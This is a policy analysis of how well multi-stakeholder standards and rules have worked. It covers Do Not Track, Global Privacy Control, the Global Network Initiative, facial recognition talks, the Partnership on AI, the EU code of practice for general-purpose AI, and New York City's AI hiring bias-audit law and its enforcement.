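Home pages on .gov addresses averaged 19.6 accessibility errors in 2025, against 51 for the whole sample. This is the best sign that legal duties help, since American federal agencies have had to make their websites accessible since 2001. However, government pages also differ in other ways, such as rarely carrying ads, and WebAIM found that pages with ads tended to have many more errors. Pages on .edu addresses, which mostly belong to American colleges, averaged 23.6.

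WCAG is therefore widely adopted in law, but compliance on the web is low and nobody has measured its effect well. The web might be even less accessible without it. Researchers could use the European Accessibility Act to study this by comparing how accessibility changed after June 2025 at European online shops covered by the Act and at similar shops that aren't.

### Do Not Track

When someone reads a news article online, the page may also load material from advertising companies, which can recognise the same browser on other sites and build a profile of its user. Do Not Track let users object by changing one browser setting, which added the line "DNT: 1" to every request the browser sent. A value of 0 meant that the user accepted tracking, and no line meant that the user had expressed no preference.

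The signal was simple to build. Microsoft and Apple added it to their browsers in early 2011 and Google followed in November 2012, according to LWN, a technology news site. The W3C set up a working group in September 2011 to write the standard. W3C's *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (2019) defined the signal but expressly set no requirements for how companies receiving it had to respond. A companion document, W3C's *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (2019), covered those requirements, which caused most of the difficulty.

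The group was multi-stakeholder. Its editors came from Adobe, Apple, Google and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group. The Digital Advertising Alliance, which represents the online advertising industry, also took part. Smaller privacy groups struggled to keep up with the calls and mailing lists, so Lee Tien of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights organisation, started a side group through which they could comment.

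Advertisers and privacy advocates disagreed about what tracking was. Advertisers were willing to stop using people's browsing history to choose ads, but wanted to keep collecting it for purposes such as market research and measuring whether ads worked. Privacy advocates wanted companies to collect less data. The advertisers' version would have changed very little for a user who doesn't want a company to keep a list of the medical pages she reads.

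They also fought over the default setting. In 2012 Microsoft announced that its next browser would send "DNT: 1" unless the user chose otherwise. Advertisers replied that they had no reason to honour a choice the user hadn't made. The W3C sided with them, and its text required the setting to be off by default. This was defensible in principle, because the signal was supposed to express the user's wishes. But most people never change a default, so the rule also ensured that most users would still be tracked.

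In 2013 the Digital Advertising Alliance withdrew from the W3C's Do Not Track working group. Consumer Watchdog's *Web Standards Group Plans To Continue Do-Not-Track Effort* reported that Peter Swire, who had just left as co-chair, was among those who doubted that the group could reach agreement. The W3C polled the remaining members on whether to stop. Microsoft wanted to continue, and two of the three chairs, from Intel and the Center for Democracy & Technology, preferred to finish the Do Not Track signal first and return to the other issues later.

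By 2018 every major browser could send the Do Not Track signal, according to W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018). Too few of the companies that received it acted on it. The W3C closed the group working on the standard on 17 January 2019, citing insufficient deployment and no sign of planned support. Apple removed the setting from Safari the next month. The University of Oxford (2020) explains that turning on the setting could make a person slightly easier to track, because an unusual browser setting can help trackers tell users apart.

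The failure had more to do with financial incentives than with the quality of the drafting. Suppose that honouring the signal would have cost an advertising company $1 million a month, and that sending someone to the meetings cost $20,000. Each month without agreement would have left the company $980,000 better off, or the full $1 million once it left the group. The group lasted 88 months, and no law would have imposed anything on the company in the meantime, so it had no financial reason to settle. Many news sites had a similar interest because they depended on advertising income, and their fear of losing it was reasonable.

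### Global Privacy Control

A second attempt began in 2020, when a group of browser makers, publishers, researchers and privacy organisations introduced Global Privacy Control. Technically it is almost the same as the first, with the browser adding a short line to its requests, but the signal invokes a legal right that some users already have to stop a business from selling their personal data or sharing it for targeted advertising.

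California requires businesses covered by its privacy law to treat the signal as a valid opt-out. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle allegations by the state's attorney general that included ignoring the signal. Colorado and Connecticut are among the states that have since required businesses to honour such signals. California will also require browsers to offer one from January 2027.

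The signal's designers could leave the hardest question to legislators. The Do Not Track group had to negotiate the meaning of tracking with the companies that made money from it, whereas California's legislature had already defined a sale of data and given people the right to refuse. But this approach gives users narrower protection. A shop that receives the signal can still record everything a visitor does on its own site, and users in places without such a law may get nothing from it.

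This is the nearest thing to a controlled comparison among the web standards, because the two signals are similar and were sent to much the same industry, but only the later one has legal backing. The comparison is imperfect because the later signal asks for less and arrived after public attitudes to privacy had hardened. A legal duty to honour the signal also doesn't prove that businesses obey it. But an advertiser can now face a financial penalty for ignoring it, which was never true of Do Not Track.

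### The Global Network Initiative

The Global Network Initiative also deals with privacy, but its members' main difficulty is with governments. Under its principles, a company should interpret a government's demand narrowly, ask for it in writing, and consider challenging it in court if it seems unlawful. A company ordered to hand over a journalist's emails, for example, should check whether the official has the authority to ask, and give no more than the law requires.

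An independent assessor reviews each member company's policies and a selection of real cases every two or three years. According to the Global Network Initiative's *Assessment Toolkit* (2025), the board, half of whose members come from companies, then decides whether the company is making "a good faith effort" to implement the principles, with improvement over time. More recently a task force of members has made an initial judgement on each company before the board decides.

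Good faith is a lenient test. Suppose an assessor finds that a company gave governments too much data in 30 of 100 cases, and in 25 of 100 two years later. The company has improved and may well be trying, so it could pass both times, even though it still violated someone's privacy in a quarter of the cases in the second assessment.

The Global Network Initiative has published reports on four rounds of assessments. The first covered Google, Microsoft and Yahoo, the 2015/16 round covered five companies, and the 2018/19 round covered 11. The board found every company compliant in the first two rounds and reached a similar verdict in 2021/22. The reports summarise the process and the board's findings, but much of the evidence is confidential. Before the board sees an assessment, the company can correct factual errors and suggest cuts. In the first round, companies also withheld some information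 from the assessors, citing legal privilege, according to the initiative's *Public report on the independent assessment process for Google, Microsoft and Yahoo* (2014).

Some of this secrecy is justified. A company that revealed how it resists a particular government might endanger its local staff, and companies wouldn't show assessors sensitive cases that might end up in the newspapers. But outsiders can't tell a strict assessment from a lenient one when both produce the same one-line verdict.

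EFF, a founding member, left on 10 October 2013, four months after Edward Snowden began to reveal the extent of American surveillance. EFF said it could no longer sign joint statements when member companies couldn't share crucial information about what the US government had demanded. It mainly blamed the government for forbidding the companies to speak, rather than the companies for being dishonest. It also doubted that any audit of a company, even an independent one, would uncover security weaknesses that governments had created in secret.

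Later events gave EFF's argument some support. In October 2016, Reuters reported that Yahoo had secretly built software in 2015 to search its users' incoming email for American intelligence. Yahoo called the report misleading. The board had found Yahoo compliant in the 2015/16 round, but its published verdict could not help anyone determine whether the report was accurate.

Earlier that year, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights had left for a different reason. Its *NYU Center for Business and Human Rights resigns its membership* (2016) objected to the terms on which the board had agreed to admit a group of telecommunications companies, seven of which accepted. Telecommunications firms face some of the most direct pressure from governments because they need licences and have staff and equipment in the country. There was therefore a strong case for admitting them, and the disagreement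 was over what to ask of them in return.

There is little evidence that membership has changed what companies do. The initiative's reports describe better procedures, and *Access welcomes the first round of GNI assessments*, from Access Now, another digital rights group, treated the first report as a step forward. None of these documents shows how often members refused or narrowed demands before and after joining, or how members compare with similar companies that didn't join. Many members now publish figures on government requests, but so does Apple, which started in 2013 without being a member. The initiative may have done good in cases it can't discuss, but readers have to take that largely on trust.

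### Tests, laws and delay

| | Can outsiders test compliance? | Is there legal backing? | Could a key party profit from delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| WCAG | Partly, by scanning any public page | Yes, but patchy and often late | Website owners save money until they must make repairs |
| Do Not Track | They could see the signal, but not most uses of the data | None that required companies to honour it | Advertisers kept their income from tracking |
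| Global Privacy Control | They can see the signal and some responses to it | Yes, in some US states | Advertisers can gain from delaying new laws |
| Global Network Initiative | Hardly, because most evidence is confidential | None | Companies gain more from a vague test than from delay |

Experience with the accessibility guidelines shows that testing alone doesn't produce compliance. Anyone can find low-contrast text in seconds, yet 83.9% of popular home pages have it. Testing does provide clear evidence of this failure, whereas the Global Network Initiative's assessments can't give either its critics or its supporters evidence that conclusive.

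Delay did the most damage where it could prevent a standard from existing. Website owners had reasons to put off repairs, but they couldn't stop the W3C from finishing WCAG. The software companies in the working group had little to lose from accessible pages, and some could expect to sell more to governments that required them. In the Do Not Track group, however, the companies whose agreement mattered most also stood to lose the most from the standard. OHCHR and GNI's *Private sector leadership in human rights-aligned standard-setting* (2025) describes a 2025 workshop where participants made the general point that a dominant technology company can undermine a standard simply by refusing to implement it.

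Developers of hiring tools are somewhere between the two. Few of them earn money from bias as such, so they have less to defend than the advertisers did. But testing costs money, and a bad result could lose them customers. The American accessibility rule also shows that deadlines are vulnerable. Its opponents could ask for more time just before it applied, without having to defeat it, and the governments that had prepared least gained the most from the extension.

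## What multi-stakeholder AI bodies have achieved so far

Bodies that deal directly with AI have had less time than the W3C, and they have mostly produced documents. One of the earliest attempts ended much as Do Not Track did, except that the privacy groups, not the advertisers, walked out.

### The facial recognition talks

In December 2013 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, announced talks on how companies use facial recognition. According to NTIA's *Privacy Multistakeholder Process*, the aim was a "voluntary, enforceable code of conduct". Companies would have been free not to adopt the code, but any that did would have had to follow it.

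Industry representatives and privacy advocates held 11 meetings between February 2014 and June 2015. On 16 June 2015, all the privacy advocates who had taken part throughout withdrew. EFF (2015) published their joint statement, whose nine signatories included people from the American Civil Liberties Union, the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Consumer Federation of America.

The dispute was about when companies should have to get people's permission before using facial recognition on them. The advocates thought permission should be required in many situations. They tried to get agreement that a company should at least ask before identifying by name someone who is walking down a public street and has never heard of the company. By their account, the industry side would not accept even that.

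Alvaro Bedoya of Georgetown University, one of the nine, said that most leading companies already turned facial recognition on only for customers who chose it, partly because of state laws. In CIO's *Privacy groups to quit US talks on facial recognition standards*, he complained that the trade associations were defending a position less protective than their own members' practice. But an association has to avoid upsetting any of its members, and a company that asks customers' permission now may not want to promise always to do so. Grant (2015) gave a simpler explanation in *Statement by Susan Grant on the Decision to Withdraw*, which was that companies had no incentive to agree to anything that might constrain their business.

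One group replied that consensus still seemed possible on transparency, notice, data security and control over sharing data with outsiders, according to AFP's *Privacy groups quit US talks on facial recognition tech* (2015). After three more meetings, the remaining participants did agree in June 2016 on a text that covers those subjects and leaves out the disputed one.

NTIA's *Privacy Best Practice Recommendations For Commercial Facial Recognition Use* tells companies nine times that they are "encouraged" to do something and only twice that they "should". Companies can easily follow the recommendations without changing much.

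| Subject | Recommendation | What a company can do and still follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Consider whether enrolment is voluntary | Enrol people without asking them |
| Sharing | Let people control sharing with outside firms that don't already have the data | Share the data with affiliated firms |
| Deletion | Explain how to delete data, if the company allows it | Not allow it |
| Jobs, credit and housing | Consider whether the data may affect who is eligible | Use the data to decide who is eligible |
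| Data quality | Take reasonable steps to maintain the data's "integrity" | Use a system that misidentifies some ethnic groups more often |

"Integrity" here means only that the source of the data is trusted, so the text does not cover accuracy across groups. It also excludes security uses such as catching shoplifters, where a false match could get an innocent customer ejected. One footnote refers to "personal wellness data", which is unrelated to faces and appears to be left over from another document.

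The Software & Information Industry Association predicted that the NTIA's recommendations on commercial facial recognition would advance privacy, transparency and accountability, according to Biometric Update's *NTIA finalizes commercial facial recognition code of conduct*. In its *Statement on NTIA Privacy Best Practice Recommendations for Commercial Facial Recognition Use* (2016), the Consumer Federation of America said the only good thing about them was that they helped make the case for legislation.

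GAO's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2020), a report by the US Congress's audit office, confirms that the talks missed their original goal, partly because the privacy groups left. Nobody seems to have measured whether companies followed the recommendations. The report does contain some evidence that laws changed what companies did, though a company might reasonably call some of the changes a burden rather than a success. Illinois, Texas and Washington require consent before a company collects certain biometric data, and industry representatives told the auditors that such laws, particularly the Illinois one, had kept companies from testing or offering the technology in those states. The auditors also read 30 company privacy policies, and 29 had a passage specifically about California's privacy law.

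Later, in 2018, the Future of Privacy Forum, whose members include companies, published voluntary principles that went further on bias than the negotiated text. Under these principles, firms should test for and eliminate meaningful differences in accuracy by race, age and gender. Industry-backed bodies can evidently write such a clause, but it is again unknown whether companies act on it.

### The Partnership on AI

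The Partnership on AI has lasted longer and published much more. By 2020 it had over 100 member organisations, more than half of them nonprofit, civic or human rights groups, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020).

The Partnership's firmest position on discrimination concerns criminal justice. In 2019 it published a report on risk assessment tools, the kind at issue in the COMPAS dispute. The report set out ten requirements for using these tools, including measuring and reducing bias, and found that jurisdictions largely failed to meet the requirements. The Partnership opposed using such algorithms to decide whom to hold before trial. It may have reached this position more easily because none of its founding companies is known for selling pretrial tools. There is no good evidence that any court stopped using such a tool as a result.

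The Partnership has also worked on the lack of data about who belongs to which group, which is an obstacle to all bias testing. In 2024 it issued guidelines for involving people in the collection of demographic data about them. Its 2025 publications included a report on detecting failures in AI agents while they work. These are useful subjects, but the publications alone don't show that the work had any effect.

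Access Now joined the Partnership on AI in about 2019. In *We just became a member of the Partnership on AI*, it said it hoped to help create and enforce "accountability mechanisms", and warned that ethical principles were only a first step towards binding safeguards. It resigned in October 2020, writing in its letter that civil society had an "increasingly smaller role" in the Partnership. It had not found that the Partnership changed its member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically. It also wanted a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, and recognised that the Partnership would not support one.

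Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, replied that changing industry practice takes time and that its programmes had been running for only two years. She said some companies had already made incremental changes. Her examples included Facebook and Microsoft taking part in a challenge to detect deepfakes, but this was research cooperation and doesn't show that either company changed how it treated people. She also said that work on fairness and transparency had influenced companies, but she declined to name them, so outsiders could not check her claim.

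This was partly because members had conflicting positions on facial recognition. Amazon and Microsoft sold it, while the American Civil Liberties Union, Amnesty International and EFF had led or supported campaigns to ban it. Lyons said the Partnership decided case by case where taking a position would have most effect, and on this subject it published educational material instead. Although civil society groups were a majority of the members, the Partnership took no position on the question many of them cared most about. A year is also a short time to judge whether a body can change a company the size of Amazon.

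In June 2020, during mass protests in the United States, Amazon and Microsoft announced that they would temporarily stop selling facial recognition to American police. This was a bigger change in conduct than any that Lyons cited, and both companies made it while the Partnership had no position on the technology.

### The EU's code for general-purpose models

The EU had independent experts draft its code of practice for general-purpose AI to try to avoid the usual stalemate. The AI Act calls for such a code, and the Commission's AI Office appointed 13 academics and other specialists to chair four working groups. Close to a thousand people and organisations commented on three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final code came out on 10 July 2025.

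The chairs decided what to accept, and participants did not have to agree on the text, so neither a trade union nor a model maker could block a clause. This made the process fast, at about ten months, but the code is therefore closer to the result of a very large consultation than to a negotiated standard.

Participants did not have equal access to the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl complained in April 2025 that model makers had their own workshops with the chairs, while most other participants were limited to written comments and crowded online meetings. The Act itself allows the AI Office to invite model makers to "participate" in drawing up a code, whereas civil society "may support the process". The chairs did need to know what was technically possible, and the code needed the companies' signatures. But groups that weren't in the workshops couldn't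 tell from the next draft which changes had been made because of them.

The code's safety chapter applies to the most capable models, whose makers have to assess "systemic" risks. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination among these risks, alongside cyberattacks and loss of control. By the third draft, it had moved to a list of additional risks that companies could consider. Civil society groups objected, as did several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act.

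The final code requires every signatory to that chapter to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not one of them. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and a company could decide that its model's effect on job applicants is one of these. If it decided otherwise, the code would not require it to do anything more about that effect.

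This result is defensible because discrimination usually depends on how someone uses a model, and the Act has separate rules for high-risk uses such as hiring. But those rules don't apply until December 2027, and an employer who builds a screening tool on someone else's model can do little about stereotypes the model has already learned.

Uptake of the code was high, with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signing shows a company's intentions, and perhaps a wish for less scrutiny from the regulator. There is no evidence yet that the code has made any model less biased, and a large effect is unlikely given how the drafters handled discrimination.

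### Certificates

Companies including Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic have announced certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on managing AI. The IEEE runs its own certification programme, CertifAIEd, which includes criteria on algorithmic bias.

Company announcements are a poor basis for estimating uptake, because firms that fail certification or never apply don't announce it. There seem to be no published figures for the share of hiring-tool makers that hold either certificate, and no studies of whether certified companies' systems are less biased than they would have been without certification.

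Such a study would face the same selection problem as research on palm oil. It would also need to test the tools themselves, since an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers only how a company manages its AI.

### A city law as a field test

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) is the closest thing to a real-world test of a bias-reporting rule. It is a statute rather than a standard, but it resembles the measurement clause a standards committee might write. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion have had to commission a yearly "bias audit" from an independent auditor, post a summary online, and tell candidates that they use the tool.

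The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The ratio compares groups' selection rates if the tool accepts or rejects people, and the share of each group scoring above the median if the tool gives scores. The median comparison can be misleading, since an employer may interview only the top scorers.

There is no pass mark, so an employer can publish a bad ratio and still comply. Publication is meant to steer job seekers away from employers with bad figures and to embarrass employers into choosing better tools. Federal and state discrimination law still applies.

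The definition of a covered tool gives employers a lot of discretion. The law applies if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that gives the tool's score 50% of the weight, the interview 30% and references 20% needs an audit. Another employer using the same tool doesn't need one if it gives the score and the interview 40% each and references 20%, because the score doesn't outweigh the interview, and applicants can't see the weights either employer uses.

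### What 391 employers posted

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents, about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%).

About 95% of the employers had no public audit, but the figures can't show how many of them were breaking the law. An employer with no public audit may not use such a tool, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover its use. It may also have sent its notices by email. Some employers may have commissioned an audit and not published it because they disliked the result. The researchers call this situation "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

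Employers also have a financial reason to stay silent. The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, and job seekers can't sue under the city law itself. But a published ratio of 0.60 could help a rejected applicant or a regulator bring a discrimination case that costs far more, and no federal rule protects employers that publish one.

The good results in published audits are hard to interpret if employers with bad results are less likely to publish. Of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% were above 0.8. But if 50 employers use covered tools with good ratios and 50 use covered tools with bad ones, and ten of the first group publish their audits but only one of the second does, 91% of published audits will look good.

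### What the audits contain

A second study, *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), examined every audit published up to early November 2024. Finding them took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central collection. There were 116 audits in 44 reports. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had posted one, while an industry report found that over 98% use software to track applicants. Not all of that software would fall under the law.

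Of these audits, 53% included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because if 4% of ratios are below 0.8 and each audit contains 20 ratios, 56% of audits would have at least one low ratio by chance alone. All the low ratios were in the figures for race or for combinations of race and sex, and none were in the overall comparison of men with women.

Missing data was a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and in several, more applicants had missing data than didn't. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, and another 50 applicants gave no answer. The published ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's would be 0.90. If those 50 were all women whom the tool rejected, the true rate for women would be 45 out of 150, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.60.

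Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for every audit that gave the number of missing applicants. In the worst case, where the missing applicants all belong to one group, 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8. They accept that this case is unlikely. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the figure was 28%. Even at that rate, a reader can't learn much from a published ratio of 0.90.

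When an employer has too little data of its own, the auditor may use "test data", as 16% of the audit reports did. In some of those reports, a random number generator produced the scores. With enough invented applicants, random scores give every group a ratio close to 1, regardless of how the actual tool behaves.

Auditors may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can post an audit that includes little or no data on its own applicants. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports on tools from the video interview company HireVue, and these reports appeared to include results from the same underlying analyses. The law allows this, but a reader can't learn from such a report how Pfizer, for example, treats its applicants.

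Pooling can also hide a disparity completely. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that the city's guidance does not distinguish ratios for a single position from ratios for all positions together. The example below shows how much this distinction can matter.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse jobs | 32 of 40 (80%) | 36 of 60 (60%) | 0.75 |
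| Office jobs | 12 of 60 (20%) | 4 of 40 (10%) | 0.50 |
| Both together | 44 of 100 (44%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 0.91 |

Women do worse than men in both kinds of job, with ratios below 0.8. The pooled ratio is still 0.91, because more of the women applied for the jobs that were easier to get. An auditor could follow the city's example calculation and publish only the pooled ratio.

By definition, no ratio should exceed 1, but 54% of the audits had at least one that did, because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. Some auditors also made claims that went well beyond the figures. One reported that tools had "passed" its checks even where most applicants' demographic data was missing, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed anything.

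A standards committee could fix several of these faults fairly easily. It could require separate ratios for each type of job, ban invented scores, and make auditors show how much the missing data could change the result. Gerchick and colleagues also recommend that employers submit every audit to a public collection and keep old ones online, because some employers had replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address. Better calculations would not affect employers who decide they don't need an audit.

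### Enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is responsible for finding those employers. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

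The department relied mainly on complaints, which hardly anyone made. When the auditors made test complaints through the city's helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. The helpline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer. Fixing the helpline will have a limited effect if applicants don't know that software assessed them.

The department had also checked the audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, on issues such as the auditors' independence and the data they used. All 32 companies had published something, so the check missed the employers that most needed checking, those that used a covered tool and posted nothing.

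*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that the department replied that it had limited resources and had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The lack of evidence is not reassuring, given how the department had looked for violations. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which produced a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' sample and would presumably gain from stricter enforcement, but their account of the Comptroller's review matches the law firm's.

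The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better reviews of audits and more use of the city's technology office. It declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for a complaint, or to fully investigate the possible violations the Comptroller had found. Wright and colleagues thought the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller concluded that the department had this power but rarely used it.

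The department may now become more active. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November note to clients, reports that the city has given the department more money and staff and a new research division. The department's commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. The firm advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use, which suggests that some still don't have a list.

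Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or just made it harder to monitor. Nobody has comparable figures from before July 2023, and the employers that publish ratios are probably not typical. Nobody knows how many job seekers have turned down an employer because of a posted ratio either, but the number can't be large because so few ratios are posted.

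The city law takes its race and sex categories from the federal rule on the EEO-1 workforce report, which the EEOC has proposed to abolish. If it does, future audits may lose their list of groups and the city may have to write its own, which would give employers, auditors and civil rights groups another definition to dispute.
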